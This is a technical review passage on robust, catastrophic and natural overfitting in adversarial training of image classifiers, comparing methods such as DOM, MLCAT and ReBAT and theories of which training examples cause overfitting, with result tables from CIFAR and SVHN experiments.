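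In the augmentation version, A changes least because neither attempt raised its loss enough. The images that the network fits most firmly are generally the hardest to raise above the loss threshold, so they are the most likely to end up as blends. For PGD training with RandAugment, Lin and colleagues set the blend strength to 0%, which leaves the original image, so A would return to training unchanged. The version of DOM with the best robust accuracy may therefore do the least to the images that the network is most confident about.

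### What "high confidence" means at each threshold

Lin and colleagues chose a separate threshold for each dataset and type of training. The table shows each threshold converted to the true-class probability above which DOM selects an image.

| Dataset | Even guess | Natural training | PGD training | RS-FGSM training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.10 | 0.2 (probability 0.82) | 1.5 (0.22) | 2.0 (0.14) |
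| CIFAR-100 | 0.01 | 0.45 (0.64) | 4.0 (0.018) | 4.6 (0.010) |
| SVHN | 0.10 | 0.02 (0.98) | 0.75 (0.47) | 1.0 (0.37) |

The term "high-confidence" fairly describes the selected images in natural training, but not in adversarial training on the two CIFAR datasets, where an image's loss can fall below the threshold even though the network misclassifies it. For RS-FGSM on CIFAR-100, the threshold is almost exactly ln 100 (4.605), the loss when the network assigns equal probability to all 100 classes. DOM therefore selects every image whose true class receives a probability above about 1%.

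These thresholds probably select most of the training set. Plain PGD training on CIFAR-10 produces a network that classifies more than 80% of natural test images correctly, and when it is correct it usually gives the true class a probability above 0.22. The removal version may therefore discard most images as soon as the warm-up ends. Afterwards it trains only on images that the network has not yet learned or has started to forget.

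A network can satisfy such a threshold and still classify an image correctly, for example with a probability of 0.22 on the true class and about 0.087 on each of the other nine. But the removal version doesn't train the network to separate the classes any further, so its logits can stay close together. Small differences between logits may mislead PGD, as they seem to with GAIRAT.

The thresholds weaken the case that natural and catastrophic overfitting share a cause. If the examples responsible for natural overfitting have a probability above 0.82, and those responsible for catastrophic overfitting on CIFAR-100 have a probability above 0.01, then "over-memorised" describes very different sets of images. The network has not memorised an image with a probability of 0.02 in any ordinary sense.

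### Results in natural training

The table gives the test error at the final checkpoint on CIFAR-10, averaged over three runs. "With DOM" means the removal version in the first row and the augmentation version in the other two.

| Augmentation | ResNet-18 | ResNet-18 with DOM | WRN-34 | WRN-34 with DOM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard crops and flips | 4.84% | 4.63% | 3.86% | 3.75% |
| AugMix | 4.52% | 4.24% | 3.69% | 3.58% |
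| RandAugment | 4.31% | 4.07% | 3.44% | 3.20% |

DOM also lowered the final error in all six comparisons on CIFAR-100, by between 0.04 and 0.27 points. Such a consistent improvement is unlikely to be chance, even though many of the individual differences are no larger than the variation between runs. On CIFAR-10, the augmentation technique itself usually made more difference than DOM. On the ResNet-18, for example, RandAugment alone lowered the error by 0.53 points, and using it through DOM lowered it by another 0.24.

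DOM replaces the ordinary use of RandAugment or AugMix rather than adding to it. The baseline augments images throughout training, while DOM augments only selected images in the second half. DOM gets a lower error with less augmentation, which supports the idea that the choice of images matters.

Lin and colleagues found small gains in other settings too. Removal reduced the final error from 35.24% to 34.99% on Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes, and from 1.75% to 1.67% for a pre-trained vision transformer on CIFAR-10. With a gradual learning-rate schedule, the difference between the best and final errors disappeared, but it had been only 0.09 points. With AugMix, however, this difference grew from 0.17 to 0.21 points on Tiny-ImageNet and from 0.05 to 0.07 on the transformer.

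### Results on robust overfitting

Lin and colleagues ran multi-step adversarial training for 200 epochs, using 10-step PGD with a perturbation budget of 8/255. The table gives their CIFAR-10 results for a PreAct ResNet-18, again averaged over three runs.

| Method | Clean, best | Clean, last | PGD-20, best | PGD-20, last | AutoAttack, best | AutoAttack, last |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain adversarial training | 81.70% | 83.59% | 52.33% | 45.16% | 48.02% | 42.70% |
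| DOM, removal | 80.23% | 80.66% | 55.48% | 52.52% | 42.87% | 32.90% |
| AugMix alone | 79.92% | 84.07% | 52.76% | 47.71% | 47.91% | 44.71% |
| DOM, AugMix | 80.87% | 84.15% | 53.54% | 49.31% | 47.98% | 45.51% |
| RandAugment alone | 82.73% | 82.40% | 52.73% | 47.84% | 48.39% | 44.27% |
| DOM, RandAugment | 83.49% | 83.74% | 52.83% | 50.39% | 48.41% | 46.62% |

Removing small-loss examples lowers final robust accuracy by 9.8 points under AutoAttack, the stricter test, and nearly doubles the robust overfitting gap, from 5.3 points to 10.0. Under PGD-20, removal looks like the best method by a wide margin, raising final robust accuracy by 7.4 points and cutting the gap from 7.2 points to 3.0.

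Lin and colleagues suggest that removal discards useful information along with the images. That loss could make the network less robust, but it should then have lowered accuracy under PGD-20 as well. Instead, accuracy under the two attacks differs by 19.6 points at the final checkpoint, compared with 2.5 points for plain adversarial training, so false robustness is the more likely explanation.

This result also weakens the argument for over-memorisation. Lin and colleagues cite the success of removal as evidence that small-loss examples cause robust overfitting, just as Yu and colleagues relied on removal curves. Given the AutoAttack results, the removal experiment no longer supports that conclusion, and only the augmentation version does.

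Augmentation through DOM reduces the decline under both attacks. DOM with RandAugment gives a final accuracy under AutoAttack 3.9 points higher than plain adversarial training. RandAugment alone accounts for 1.6 of those points and DOM for the other 2.4, which is a little over two standard errors (the figures are rounded). With AugMix, DOM adds 0.8 points, about one standard error, which could easily be chance.

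The best accuracy under AutoAttack differs little between methods. It is 48.02% for plain adversarial training, 48.39% for RandAugment alone and 48.41% for DOM with RandAugment, and the standard deviation of the plain runs is 0.49 points. DOM therefore preserves robustness that the network would otherwise lose, but does not raise its peak robustness. Stopping plain adversarial training early gives 48.02%, which is 1.4 points more than DOM achieves at the end of training. At the best checkpoint, DOM's advantage is in clean accuracy, which with RandAugment is 1.8 points above the plain baseline.

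Weight perturbation preserved more. In Yu and colleagues' experiments with the same architecture and a similar baseline, MLCAT finished at 50.32% under AutoAttack.

On CIFAR-100, no version of DOM reached plain adversarial training's peak accuracy of 25.19% under AutoAttack. DOM with AugMix came closest, at 25.09%. It raised final accuracy from 19.81% to 21.84%, while DOM with removal lowered it to 17.59%.

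A smaller gap between best and final accuracy can be misleading, as the SVHN results show. With RandAugment, DOM reduced the gap under AutoAttack from 1.74 points to 0.23, but mostly because the best accuracy fell from 46.02% to 44.82%. Final accuracy rose by only 0.31 points, from 44.28% to 44.59%.

### Results on catastrophic overfitting

DOM makes a much larger difference to single-step training. Lin and colleagues trained networks with RS-FGSM for 100 epochs on CIFAR-10 and 50 on CIFAR-100, long enough for training without DOM to collapse on both. The table gives accuracy at the final checkpoint.

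| Method | CIFAR-10: clean | CIFAR-10: PGD-20 | CIFAR-10: AutoAttack | CIFAR-100: clean | CIFAR-100: PGD-20 | CIFAR-100: AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain RS-FGSM | 87.77% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 60.28% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| DOM, removal | 71.66% | 47.09% | 17.10% | 26.39% | 12.68% | 7.65% |
| AugMix alone | 88.82% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 48.05% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| DOM, AugMix | 84.31% | 45.15% | 41.16% | 63.03% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
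| RandAugment alone | 84.63% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 59.39% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| DOM, RandAugment | 84.52% | 50.10% | 42.53% | 55.09% | 27.44% | 21.38% |

Neither augmentation technique prevents the collapse by itself, but on CIFAR-10 both do when DOM applies them selectively. The paper's strongest result is with RandAugment, where accuracy under AutoAttack, a strong attack, rises from zero to 42.53% and clean accuracy is almost unchanged from RandAugment alone.

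DOM with RandAugment also produces a more robust network than early stopping would have saved from the same training setup. The best checkpoint of plain RS-FGSM reached 42.17% under PGD-20, and its accuracy under AutoAttack would almost certainly be lower. But DOM with RandAugment is not necessarily better than a well-tuned short run, since the RS-FGSM network that Wong and colleagues published scored 43.21% under AutoAttack.

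Removal prevents complete collapse, but on CIFAR-10 it lowers clean accuracy by 16 points and leaves accuracy under AutoAttack 30 points below accuracy under PGD-20. On CIFAR-100, clean accuracy falls from 60.28% to 26.39%. This drop is unsurprising because the threshold equals the loss of an even guess, so the second half of training uses only images that the network is getting badly wrong.

Robust accuracy on CIFAR-100 stayed at zero when DOM used AugMix, even with up to five attempts per image. Lin and colleagues attribute this to AugMix being too weak to break the over-memorisation. The threshold is especially hard for AugMix to meet because an augmented image passes only if the model gives the true class a lower probability than chance. AugMix blends its distortions with the original image, which tends to keep the object recognisable. Most selected images probably failed every attempt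 and entered training as half-and-half blends.

On SVHN, all three versions prevented the collapse. Plain RS-FGSM finished at 0.00% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 32.22% for removal, 37.67% for DOM with AugMix and 36.69% for DOM with RandAugment. Clean accuracy was between 7 and 12 points lower than without DOM.

### Adaptive thresholds and other settings

Because a separate threshold for every setting is inconvenient, Lin and colleagues also tried an adaptive threshold that depends on the losses in the current batch. They kept its parameter at 40% throughout. In natural training on CIFAR-10, it worked about as well as the fixed thresholds, with a final error of 4.68% for removal and 3.94% for DOM with RandAugment.

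In adversarial training, they tested the adaptive threshold only with removal on CIFAR-10, and only against PGD-20. The accuracies in the table are converted from their error rates.

| Training | Best | Last | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-step, plain | 52.33% | 45.16% | 7.17 |
| Multi-step, fixed threshold of 1.5 | 55.48% | 52.52% | 2.96 |
| Multi-step, adaptive threshold | 53.43% | 47.17% | 6.26 |
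| Single-step, plain | 42.17% | 0.00% | 42.17 |
| Single-step, adaptive threshold | 45.48% | 43.64% | 1.84 |

The adaptive threshold prevented catastrophic overfitting but left most of the robust overfitting. It falls as the network fits its training set, so late in training it selects only images that the network fits well relative to the rest of the batch. The fixed threshold keeps selecting every image with a probability above 0.22. If examples with a small loss relative to the batch caused robust overfitting, removing them should have reduced it more. The large improvement with the fixed threshold may instead come from its effect on PGD. Without results under AutoAttack, we can't tell how much of either improvement is real.

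Lin and colleagues found a similar problem when they varied the fixed threshold. In natural training, 0.2 was a compromise, because a threshold that was too low missed the harmful examples and one that was too high left the network with too little to learn from. In adversarial training, higher thresholds tended to give higher robust accuracy under PGD but made networks more vulnerable to AutoAttack. A researcher who tuned the threshold with PGD would therefore keep raising it and end up with a less robust network.

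The length of the warm-up also matters. If removal starts too early, the network misses essential information, and if it starts too late, over-memorisation has already begun. Lin and colleagues therefore start removal at the first drop in learning rate.

Experiments on the augmentation version of DOM varied the augmentation strength and the number of attempts, using AugMix in natural training. Strong augmentation or many attempts could distort images beyond recognition, while mild settings changed them too little. DOM still beat ordinary AugMix with a single attempt or a strength of 0%. At 0%, images that never pass the threshold stay unchanged, so the benefit must come from the images that do pass. These experiments did not cover adversarial training, where DOM uses different settings.

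Lin and colleagues report these comparisons as test error and also choose their settings by test error, so the settings may suit chance features of the test images. This matters little for catastrophic overfitting, where the differences exceed 40 points, but more for natural training, where a typical gain is 0.2 points.

### Whether one cause explains all three

The results on catastrophic overfitting show that DOM can prevent a collapse, but not that the collapse came from memorising particular examples. Wong and colleagues found that accuracy under PGD falls to zero on the training images too. If a network had memorised how to resist attacks on certain training images, it should still resist PGD on those images. The collapsed network instead fails to generalise from one attack to another, which is different from failing to generalise from training images to test images.

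The jump in confidence has another explanation in this case. When catastrophic overfitting sets in, the single-step attack stops finding harmful perturbations, so the losses on its adversarial examples drop. The number of small-loss adversarial examples would therefore rise suddenly whether or not memorisation had caused the overfitting.

In his thesis, Lin attributes catastrophic overfitting more specifically to "pseudo-robust shortcuts", which are associated with large weights in the early layers and defend against single-step attacks without providing real robustness. To test this, he deleted the largest 10% of the weights in the first five layers of a network that had already collapsed. Accuracy under FGSM fell by 22 points, while accuracy under PGD recovered slightly, to 2.65%. Deleting small weights from the same layers had a negligible effect, and deleting large weights from later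 layers was less effective.

The thesis argues that the shortcuts trigger the process by distorting the network's decision boundaries. This produces perturbed images that fail to mislead the network, and training on them distorts the boundaries further. Lin then proposes over-memorisation as the broader idea that links this process to natural and robust overfitting. The two accounts are compatible, but they identify different causes. A shortcut in the early layers could make many images easy to classify at once, so the network's confidence would jump without it memorising any one of them.

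One of the thesis's comparisons is also evidence against a simple shared cause of robust and catastrophic overfitting. Ordinary adversarial weight perturbation greatly reduces robust overfitting, but it did not prevent catastrophic overfitting. The network finished with 88.47% clean accuracy and 0.00% robust accuracy. A modified version that let the perturbations accumulate across updates prevented it, but clean accuracy was only 30.00%. Lin's own method also accumulates perturbations, and makes them larger in the early layers. If the same process caused both kinds of overfitting, a remedy for one would be more likely to work on the other without such changes.

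However, RandAugment failed to prevent the collapse when applied to every image throughout training, but succeeded when DOM applied it only to images below the threshold and only in the second half of training. Together with the smaller gains in natural training and under multi-step attacks, this suggests that continued training on well-fitted images contributes to all three kinds of overfitting. The contribution seems large in single-step adversarial training, moderate in multi-step adversarial training and slight in natural training.

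Lin and colleagues acknowledge that they have no theoretical analysis of what the three kinds of overfitting share, and the thesis repeats this limitation. Theoretical work has made some progress, but only on the multi-step case. Li and Li (2025), in *On the Clean Generalization and Robust Overfitting in Adversarial Training*, analyse a two-layer convolutional network trained on perturbed, structured data. They prove that training passes through three stages and ends in what they call robust memorisation, where the network does well on new natural examples but is robust only on its training examples. The proof does not extend to catastrophic overfitting.

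## Which examples cause robust overfitting

Lin et al. and Yu et al. blame robust overfitting on training examples that the network fits well, while Lee et al. blame examples that are hard to fit. Evaluation with weak attacks cannot fully explain the disagreement, because each side has a method that improved robustness under a strong attack.

### The two arguments

Lee and colleagues defend the hard-example argument, as do Liu and colleagues with a different measure of difficulty:

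1. Some training images have no robust features that the network can learn from other images.
2. After the learning rate drops, the network fits these images anyway by memorising them.
3. What it memorises does not carry over to new images and makes the network easier to attack.
4. Training should therefore put less pressure on the network to fit these images.

Yu and colleagues defend the small-loss argument:

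1. An adversarial example improves robustness only if the attack has made it difficult for the network.
2. As the network becomes more robust, an attack with a fixed budget stops making some examples difficult, and their losses fall below a threshold.
3. Fitting these examples any further lowers robustness on new images.
4. Training should therefore keep their losses from falling so low.

The third premise is the weakest in both arguments. For hard examples, the main support is that pruning them raised robust accuracy by one or two percentage points, but much of the decline remained. For small-loss examples, weight perturbation gives good evidence that limiting the fit helps, but Yu and colleagues do not explain why fitting easy examples would reduce robustness rather than just waste updates, which would slow progress but not reverse it.

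### Why small budgets do not settle the question

Both sides cite the absence of robust overfitting at small perturbation budgets. Dong and colleagues, who also blame hard examples, argue that one-hot labels suit images better when perturbations are small. Lee and colleagues found that as the budget grew, robust test accuracy fell more steeply after the learning rate dropped, and training accuracy on hard examples rose more steeply. They infer that larger budgets force the network to memorise more examples. Yu and colleagues argue that a small loss is normal under a weak attack and is a problem only when the attack is supposed to be strong.

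Both arguments explain the observation, so it isn't evidence for one over the other. Results at very large training budgets don't distinguish them either. Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Balance, Imbalance, and Rebalance*, varied the budget from 0 to 20/255 and found that overfitting was worst at about 10/255 and eased at larger budgets. A very strong attack could reduce overfitting by preventing the network from memorising hard examples, but it could equally do so by preventing examples from becoming easy.

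### Whether both accounts describe the same examples

The two sides measure difficulty at different times. Lee and colleagues count errors over the first 90 epochs, while Yu and colleagues check each example's current loss. Yu and colleagues found that most of the overfitting came from examples whose loss became small only after epoch 100. Suppose a network misclassifies an image in 63 of the first 90 epochs, and the image's adversarial loss then falls from 2.5 at epoch 100 (a true-class probability of 0.08) to 0.5 at epoch 150 (a probability of 0.61). Lee and colleagues would class this image as hard, but by epoch 150 Yu and colleagues would class it as a small-loss example.

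The two accounts may describe largely the same images, one before the network memorises them and the other after. This is only a hypothesis, because neither group reports how many examples fit both descriptions, but some indirect evidence supports it.

Wang and colleagues saved the adversarial examples that a network misclassified at epoch 60, then used them to test a checkpoint from epoch 150 or later. The later network classified most of them correctly if the learning rate had dropped, but fewer than 25% if it had not. This shows that networks fit many previously difficult examples after the drop, although a new attack on the later network might have fooled it on some of the same images.

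Lee and Chung trained 60 networks of each architecture, using six training methods and ten random seeds, and examined each network at its peak robust accuracy. All 60 ResNet-18 networks misclassified the same 5,217 of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images, which Lee and Chung call robustly unlearnable. But a network can fit very hard images if it keeps training on them. The network that Lee and colleagues trained reached up to 100% robust accuracy on the 5,000 hardest images. A correctly classified image usually has a loss below 1.5, Yu and colleagues' threshold for small-loss examples. If the unlearnable images behave like those 5,000, most of them probably become small-loss examples by the end of training.

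The reverse may not hold, because many examples whose loss becomes small late in training may have been only moderately difficult. The ten ResNet-18 networks trained with PGD all misclassified the same 8,360 images and all correctly classified the same 25,927. Each network therefore misclassified between 8,360 and 24,073 images at its peak. If a network went on to fit every image it had misclassified, the 8,360 shared images could make up as little as 35% of them.

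One of Yu and colleagues' own results also counts against the hypothesis. They removed large-loss examples at about epoch 100, and robust overfitting still occurred. If the harmful examples all had large losses at that point, removing them should have prevented it. However, the experiment removed examples within chosen loss ranges, so moderately difficult ones may have stayed in the training set. Training on fewer images may also have caused some overfitting. If neither explains the result, examples that were already easy at epoch 100 must be able to cause overfitting.

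One ordinary PGD run could measure the overlap if it recorded every training example's natural error and adversarial loss at each epoch. Researchers could then count how many of the 5,000 hardest examples were above the loss threshold at epoch 100 and later fell below it. The fair comparison is with other examples that were above the threshold at epoch 100, since examples already below it could not make this move.

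Testing whether the shared examples cause the overfitting would require a second run. The first run would sort the images into groups, and the second would use a new random seed and limit the fit to one group at a time. Sorting the images in advance is reasonable because difficulty rankings agree closely between seeds. The groups should be equal in size and have the same mix of classes, and each network should be tested with AutoAttack at its best and last checkpoints. The table shows the results expected under each argument.

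| Group whose fit training limits | If memorising hard examples does the damage | If fitting small-loss examples does the damage |
|---|---|---|
| Hard early, small-loss later | Less overfitting | Less overfitting |
| Moderately difficult early, small-loss later | Little change | Less overfitting |
| Hard early, large-loss throughout | Little change unless the network has partly memorised them | No improvement |
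| Small-loss before and after the drop | No improvement, possible harm | Some improvement |

If the hypothesis is right, limiting how closely the model fits the first group should remove most of the decline, and doing the same for the other groups should remove much less of it.

### Examples that were always easy

Even if the overlap were large, the two sides would still recommend opposite treatments for images that the network learns early and never finds difficult again. Difficulty-proportional label smoothing barely changes their labels, so the network can keep growing more confident about them. MLCAT raises their loss, because Yu and colleagues chose not to distinguish them from examples that became easy later.

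Several results favour keeping easy images in the training set and leaving their labels unchanged. Lee and colleagues found that removing the easiest images lowered robust accuracy. Mild label smoothing also lowered it when they smoothed only the labels of easy examples, but raised it when they smoothed only those of hard examples.

Liu and colleagues trained networks with PGD on 10,000 CIFAR-10 images. Robust test performance declined late in training when they chose the images at random, but not when they chose the easiest ones. The easiest images almost certainly reached small losses, so a small loss alone does not seem to cause overfitting. But the easiest images look very similar to one another, and a network trained only on them may have less robustness to lose than one trained on a varied set.

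The evidence for restraining small-loss examples doesn't separate those that were easy before the drop from those that had recently become easy. MLCAT's weight perturbation improved accuracy under AutoAttack, but it acted on every example below the threshold, so the benefit could have come entirely from the recently easy ones. Label smoothing changes the answer the network should give, while weight perturbation keeps the one-hot label and makes the network fit it at slightly altered weights. Examples that were already easy might therefore benefit from perturbation even if softer labels do harm. Applying MLCAT only to those examples would test this.

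### Learning-rate decay and the minimax game

Wang and colleagues attribute robust overfitting to the training process rather than to a fixed group of examples. They describe adversarial training as a game between an attacker, which changes the images to raise the loss, and a trainer, which changes the weights to lower it. While the learning rate is high, neither gains much advantage, and robust accuracy stays roughly constant. Lowering the rate makes weight updates more precise, so the trainer can fit adversarial examples that it previously could not, while the attack is no stronger than before.

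They explain the damage by appealing to non-robust features, which a small perturbation can reverse. Suppose an attack changes a picture of a dog so that the network predicts "cat". The perturbed picture contains faint patterns that usually indicate a cat. After the learning rate drops, the network manages to fit the label "dog", and in doing so it learns to associate some of those patterns with dogs. An attacker can then take a new picture of a cat, add more of the same cat patterns, and make the network predict "dog".

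This explanation predicts that if attacks often made the network mistake training dogs for cats before the drop, it should mistake test cats for dogs more often afterwards. Wang and colleagues found that this correlation across pairs of classes grew after the drop and stayed close to zero without one. Under attack, the error rates in the two directions, such as cat-to-dog and dog-to-cat, also moved closer together. General memorisation would not obviously produce this pattern.

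They also found that larger drops in the learning rate, up to a factor of 20, made robust overfitting steadily worse. Without a drop, it did not appear during their runs. But robust overfitting can occur without one. Rice and colleagues saw robust accuracy on SVHN decline before any drop, and Dong, Liu and Shang saw robust test error rise during a much longer run at a fixed rate. A lower learning rate may speed up memorisation that would eventually happen anyway.

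The remedy, ReBAT, combines a smaller drop in learning rate with an extra loss term:

$$L\big(f_\theta(x'),y\big)+\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}\big(f_\theta(x')\,\|\,f_\phi(x')\big)$$

Here θ is the network's current weights, φ is a moving average of its past weights, and x′ is an adversarial example. The KL term measures how far the current network's probabilities are from those of the averaged network, and λ scales this term. The table gives results for a PreAct ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, with the best checkpoint chosen on validation images.

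| Method | Clean, best | Clean, last | AutoAttack, best | AutoAttack, last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain adversarial training | 81.61% | 84.67% | 47.51% | 42.31% |
| Weight averaging | 83.50% | 84.94% | 49.89% | 43.83% |
| Adversarial weight perturbation | 81.11% | 80.62% | 50.09% | 49.85% |
| ReBAT | 81.86% | 81.91% | 51.13% | 51.22% |

ReBAT removed the decline and reached a higher peak without sorting examples by difficulty or loss. This supports restraining the trainer, but it doesn't confirm the explanation based on non-robust features. The averaged network's predictions also act as soft targets, so Dong and colleagues could attribute part of the gain to less reliance on the one-hot label.

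Raising the attacker's training budget after the drop, up to 12/255, also reduced overfitting and improved robustness under PGD-20, but a budget of 16/255 interfered with learning. Yu and colleagues obtained a similar effect by strengthening the attack only on small-loss examples.

Wang and colleagues did not test removing examples, but their mechanism implies that the harmful ones are those that the attack defeats before the learning-rate drop and the network fits afterwards. Removing these examples at the drop should therefore reduce overfitting. Removing examples that the attack never defeats should help little, because the network never has to assign another class's features to them. Like the reconciliation, the minimax account gives no reason to restrain examples that were always easy.

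### Flatness of the weight-loss landscape

Robust overfitting may also depend on how sharply the adversarial loss rises when the weights change slightly. Wu and colleagues found that the loss rises more sharply as robust overfitting develops, and that adversarial weight perturbation limits both the sharpness and the overfitting. Dong and colleagues compared four complexity measures and found that flatness of the weight-loss landscape was the most reliable indicator of the gap between robust training and test accuracy.

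This kind of correlation could arise if memorisation makes the landscape sharp but sharpness itself has no effect on robustness. The success of weight perturbation is stronger evidence that sharpness matters, because the method changes sharpness directly. But it also makes the training set harder to fit, so we can't tell which of the two changes matters. Flatness is also not enough to prevent robust overfitting. Weight averaging tends to find flatter solutions, yet in Wang and colleagues' comparison the averaged network still lost 6 points under AutoAttack.

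Wang and colleagues treat flatness as one way of restraining the trainer, which makes it part of the minimax account. Flatness alone does not predict which examples to remove, because that depends on which ones make the loss landscape sharp. Yu and colleagues found that perturbing the weights against small-loss examples worked better than perturbing them against large-loss ones, which suggests that closely fitted examples matter most. Researchers could check this by perturbing a trained network's weights in the same way and comparing how much the loss rises on images that were always easy and on images that became easy late in training.

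### Learning true features and memorising noise

Li and Li study how a network can classify new natural images well but resist attacks only on its training images. Part of their explanation is that such a network can be relatively simple. It can be an ordinary accurate classifier whose output is changed only within the perturbation budget of each training image, where it always returns that image's label. For N training images with D input values each, this change needs roughly N × D extra parameters, ignoring logarithmic factors. In the worst case, a classifier that is also robust on new images needs a number of parameters that grows exponentially with D.

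This shows only that memorisation can be cheaper than general robustness. To show that training can actually lead there, Li and Li analyse a two-layer network on artificial images with two classes. One patch of each image contains a signal of strength α that indicates the class, and the other patches contain random noise. During training, the attack can weaken the signal by up to δ, which is only slightly less than α. For training image i, the network's margin in favour of the correct class under attack is approximately:

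$$(\alpha-\delta)^q\,U+V_i$$

where U measures how well the network has learned the signal, V_i measures how well it has memorised the noise in that image, and q is the power in the network's activation function.

With α = 10, δ = 9, q = 3 and U = 0.005, the signal contributes 10³ × 0.005 = 5 without an attack, enough to classify a natural image correctly. Under attack, it contributes only 1³ × 0.005 = 0.005. If the network has also memorised a training image's noise with V_i = 5, it still classifies that image correctly under attack. A new image has different noise, so it has almost no protection against the attack.

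Li and Li prove that the network first learns part of the signal. It then almost stops learning the signal and memorises the noise in the training images until it resists attacks on those images. By the end of training, clean test error and robust training error are both close to zero, while robust test error is at least about one half. The result does not prove that robust test accuracy peaks earlier in training.

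Their simulation reached 100% clean and robust accuracy on the training set, and 98.5% clean and 17.5% robust accuracy on the test set. However, its attack budget equalled the signal strength, so the attacker could erase the signal completely and no classifier could have been reliably robust. In a more realistic experiment on CIFAR-10, Li and Li made a network up to ten times wider and its robust training accuracy rose from 64.19% to 99.57%, which is consistent with robust memorisation needing extra capacity.

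In this theory the network memorises every training example, so it would still memorise the rest if one group were removed. That conflicts with Liu and colleagues' finding that training on the easiest images produced no late decline. The conflict may come from the theory's assumption that the attack nearly cancels the signal in every image, which makes all of them hard.

Lee and Chung build on this theory with a model in which some images contain a robust feature that the network can learn and others contain one that it cannot represent. The attack weakens these features without erasing them. Once the network has learned the first feature, the images that contain it have little further influence on the weights. The other images continue to produce large gradients, and the network eventually fits them by memorising their noise.

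Lee and Chung prove that robust test error approaches zero if every training image is learnable, but stays near one half or above if even a few are not. They measure this error on new learnable images, so memorising a few unusual examples can make the network vulnerable on ordinary ones. An attacker can add the memorised noise pattern to a new image and outweigh the correctly learned feature. Their model therefore provides a mechanism for the third premise of the hard-example argument, although it assumes that the network cannot represent the second feature.

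To test the prediction, Lee and Chung built CIFAR-10 training subsets and replaced between 0% and 20% of the learnable images with unlearnable ones. A ResNet-18 trained with PGD overfitted more as the share of unlearnable images increased. Replacing images avoids a problem with pruning experiments, which shrink the training set.

Whether an image is unlearnable also depends on the network. With the same selection procedure, the number of unlearnable images fell from 8,979 for the small MobileNet-V2 to 1,559 for the larger WRN-34-10. Most of the images that a small network cannot learn therefore contain information that a larger one can use, and removing images selected for one architecture may discard useful data for another.

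The theory also predicts that unlearnable images can stay in the training set if their targets are uncertain enough. Lee and Chung compared two robust teachers across five distillation methods. One teacher's predictions for the unlearnable images were almost certain, with an average entropy of 0.059. The other's had an average entropy of 1.882, close to the maximum of 2.30 for ten classes. Robust test accuracy fell from its peak by an average of 7.23 points with the low-entropy teacher and 0.53 points with the high-entropy one. Final accuracy under AutoAttack averaged 40.68% with the low-entropy teacher and 50.59% with the high-entropy one.

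Two teachers can differ in many ways besides their confidence on unlearnable images, but across a wide collection of published networks, teachers that were more uncertain about these images also tended to produce more robust students. Teachers that were more robust themselves tended to produce less robust students. In the theoretical model, good and bad teachers are equally confident about learnable images, so the benefit comes entirely from uncertainty about the unlearnable ones.

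## Costs in clean accuracy and compute, and comparison with more data

Methods that limit memorisation usually make a network less confident on its training images, and some also lower its clean accuracy. A classifier predicts whichever class has the highest probability, so low confidence alone does not cause errors. The risk to accuracy comes from images that the network does not yet classify correctly.

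### Why restraint can lower clean accuracy

In cross-entropy training, the push on the true class's logit equals the target probability minus the current one. For a hard image with a true-class probability of 0.3, a one-hot label gives a push of 0.7, and a softened target of 0.5 gives only 0.2. The weaker push may never raise the true class's logit above a competing class's. If Feldman is right that fitting rare images helps a network classify similar new ones, the network then loses accuracy on those too.

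Plain adversarial training gains clean accuracy late in training, while its robustness declines. In the CIFAR-10 runs of Hameed and Buesser, clean accuracy rose from 82.03% at the best robust checkpoint to 84.37% at the end. A method that prevents late fitting may miss this gain, so the clean accuracy it appears to lose depends on which checkpoint of plain training is the baseline.

The table compares each method's final CIFAR-10 network with plain adversarial training in the same experiments, in percentage points. The first two rows use results from Hameed and Buesser, and the other three from Lin and colleagues.

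| Method | Clean, against plain last | Clean, against plain best | AutoAttack, against plain best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temporal ensembling | −1.64 | +0.70 | +0.91 |
| MLCAT with weight perturbation | −2.59 | −0.25 | +1.92 |
| DOM, removal | −2.93 | −1.04 | −15.12 |
| DOM, AugMix | +0.56 | +2.45 | −2.51 |
| DOM, RandAugment | +0.15 | +2.04 | −1.40 |

Compared with early stopping, only removal clearly lowers clean accuracy, and it lowers robustness far more. Weight perturbation loses almost no clean accuracy and gains nearly 2 points of accuracy under AutoAttack. DOM with augmentation ends with higher clean accuracy than early stopping but less robustness.

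The effect on clean accuracy also varies by dataset. Hameed and Buesser describe lower clean accuracy as a side effect of these remedies, but their results show a drop only at the last checkpoint on CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-100, final clean accuracy was 56.93% for plain training, 56.94% with temporal ensembling and 57.96% with weight perturbation. On SVHN, weight perturbation raised final clean accuracy by 2 points.

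Lee and colleagues varied the strength of their difficulty-proportional label smoothing on CIFAR-10 and found that clean accuracy falls as the smoothing gets stronger. The setting λ is the true-class target for the hardest image, and robust accuracy is measured under the A³ attack.

| λ | PGD training: clean | PGD training: robust | TRADES: clean | TRADES: robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No smoothing | 87.19% | 51.80% | 85.66% | 54.08% |
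| 0.9 | 87.73% | 52.37% | 85.49% | 54.39% |
| 0.7 | 87.25% | 53.17% | 85.41% | 54.80% |
| 0.5 | 87.13% | 54.03% | 85.36% | 55.19% |
| 0.3 | 86.09% | 54.29% | 84.95% | 55.22% |
| 0.1 | 85.20% | 53.92% | 84.06% | 55.38% |

Clean accuracy barely changes as λ falls to 0.5, and robustness rises by 1 to 2 points. Below 0.5, clean accuracy falls by more than a point and robustness hardly improves. At λ = 0.1, the hardest image has the same target probability for all ten classes, so its label carries no information about its class. On CIFAR-100 with TRADES, moderate smoothing raised clean accuracy from 60.78% to 63.32% and robust accuracy from 28.05% to 29.68%.

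### Boundary examples and a loss on natural images

Hameed and Buesser tried to recover clean accuracy while keeping the protection against robust overfitting. Under plain adversarial training on CIFAR-10, the average true-class probability on training images rose above 0.5 after the first drop in learning rate, while with weight perturbation it stayed near 0.4. With temporal ensembling, the share of images with a loss below 0.5 was between the shares for plain training and weight perturbation.

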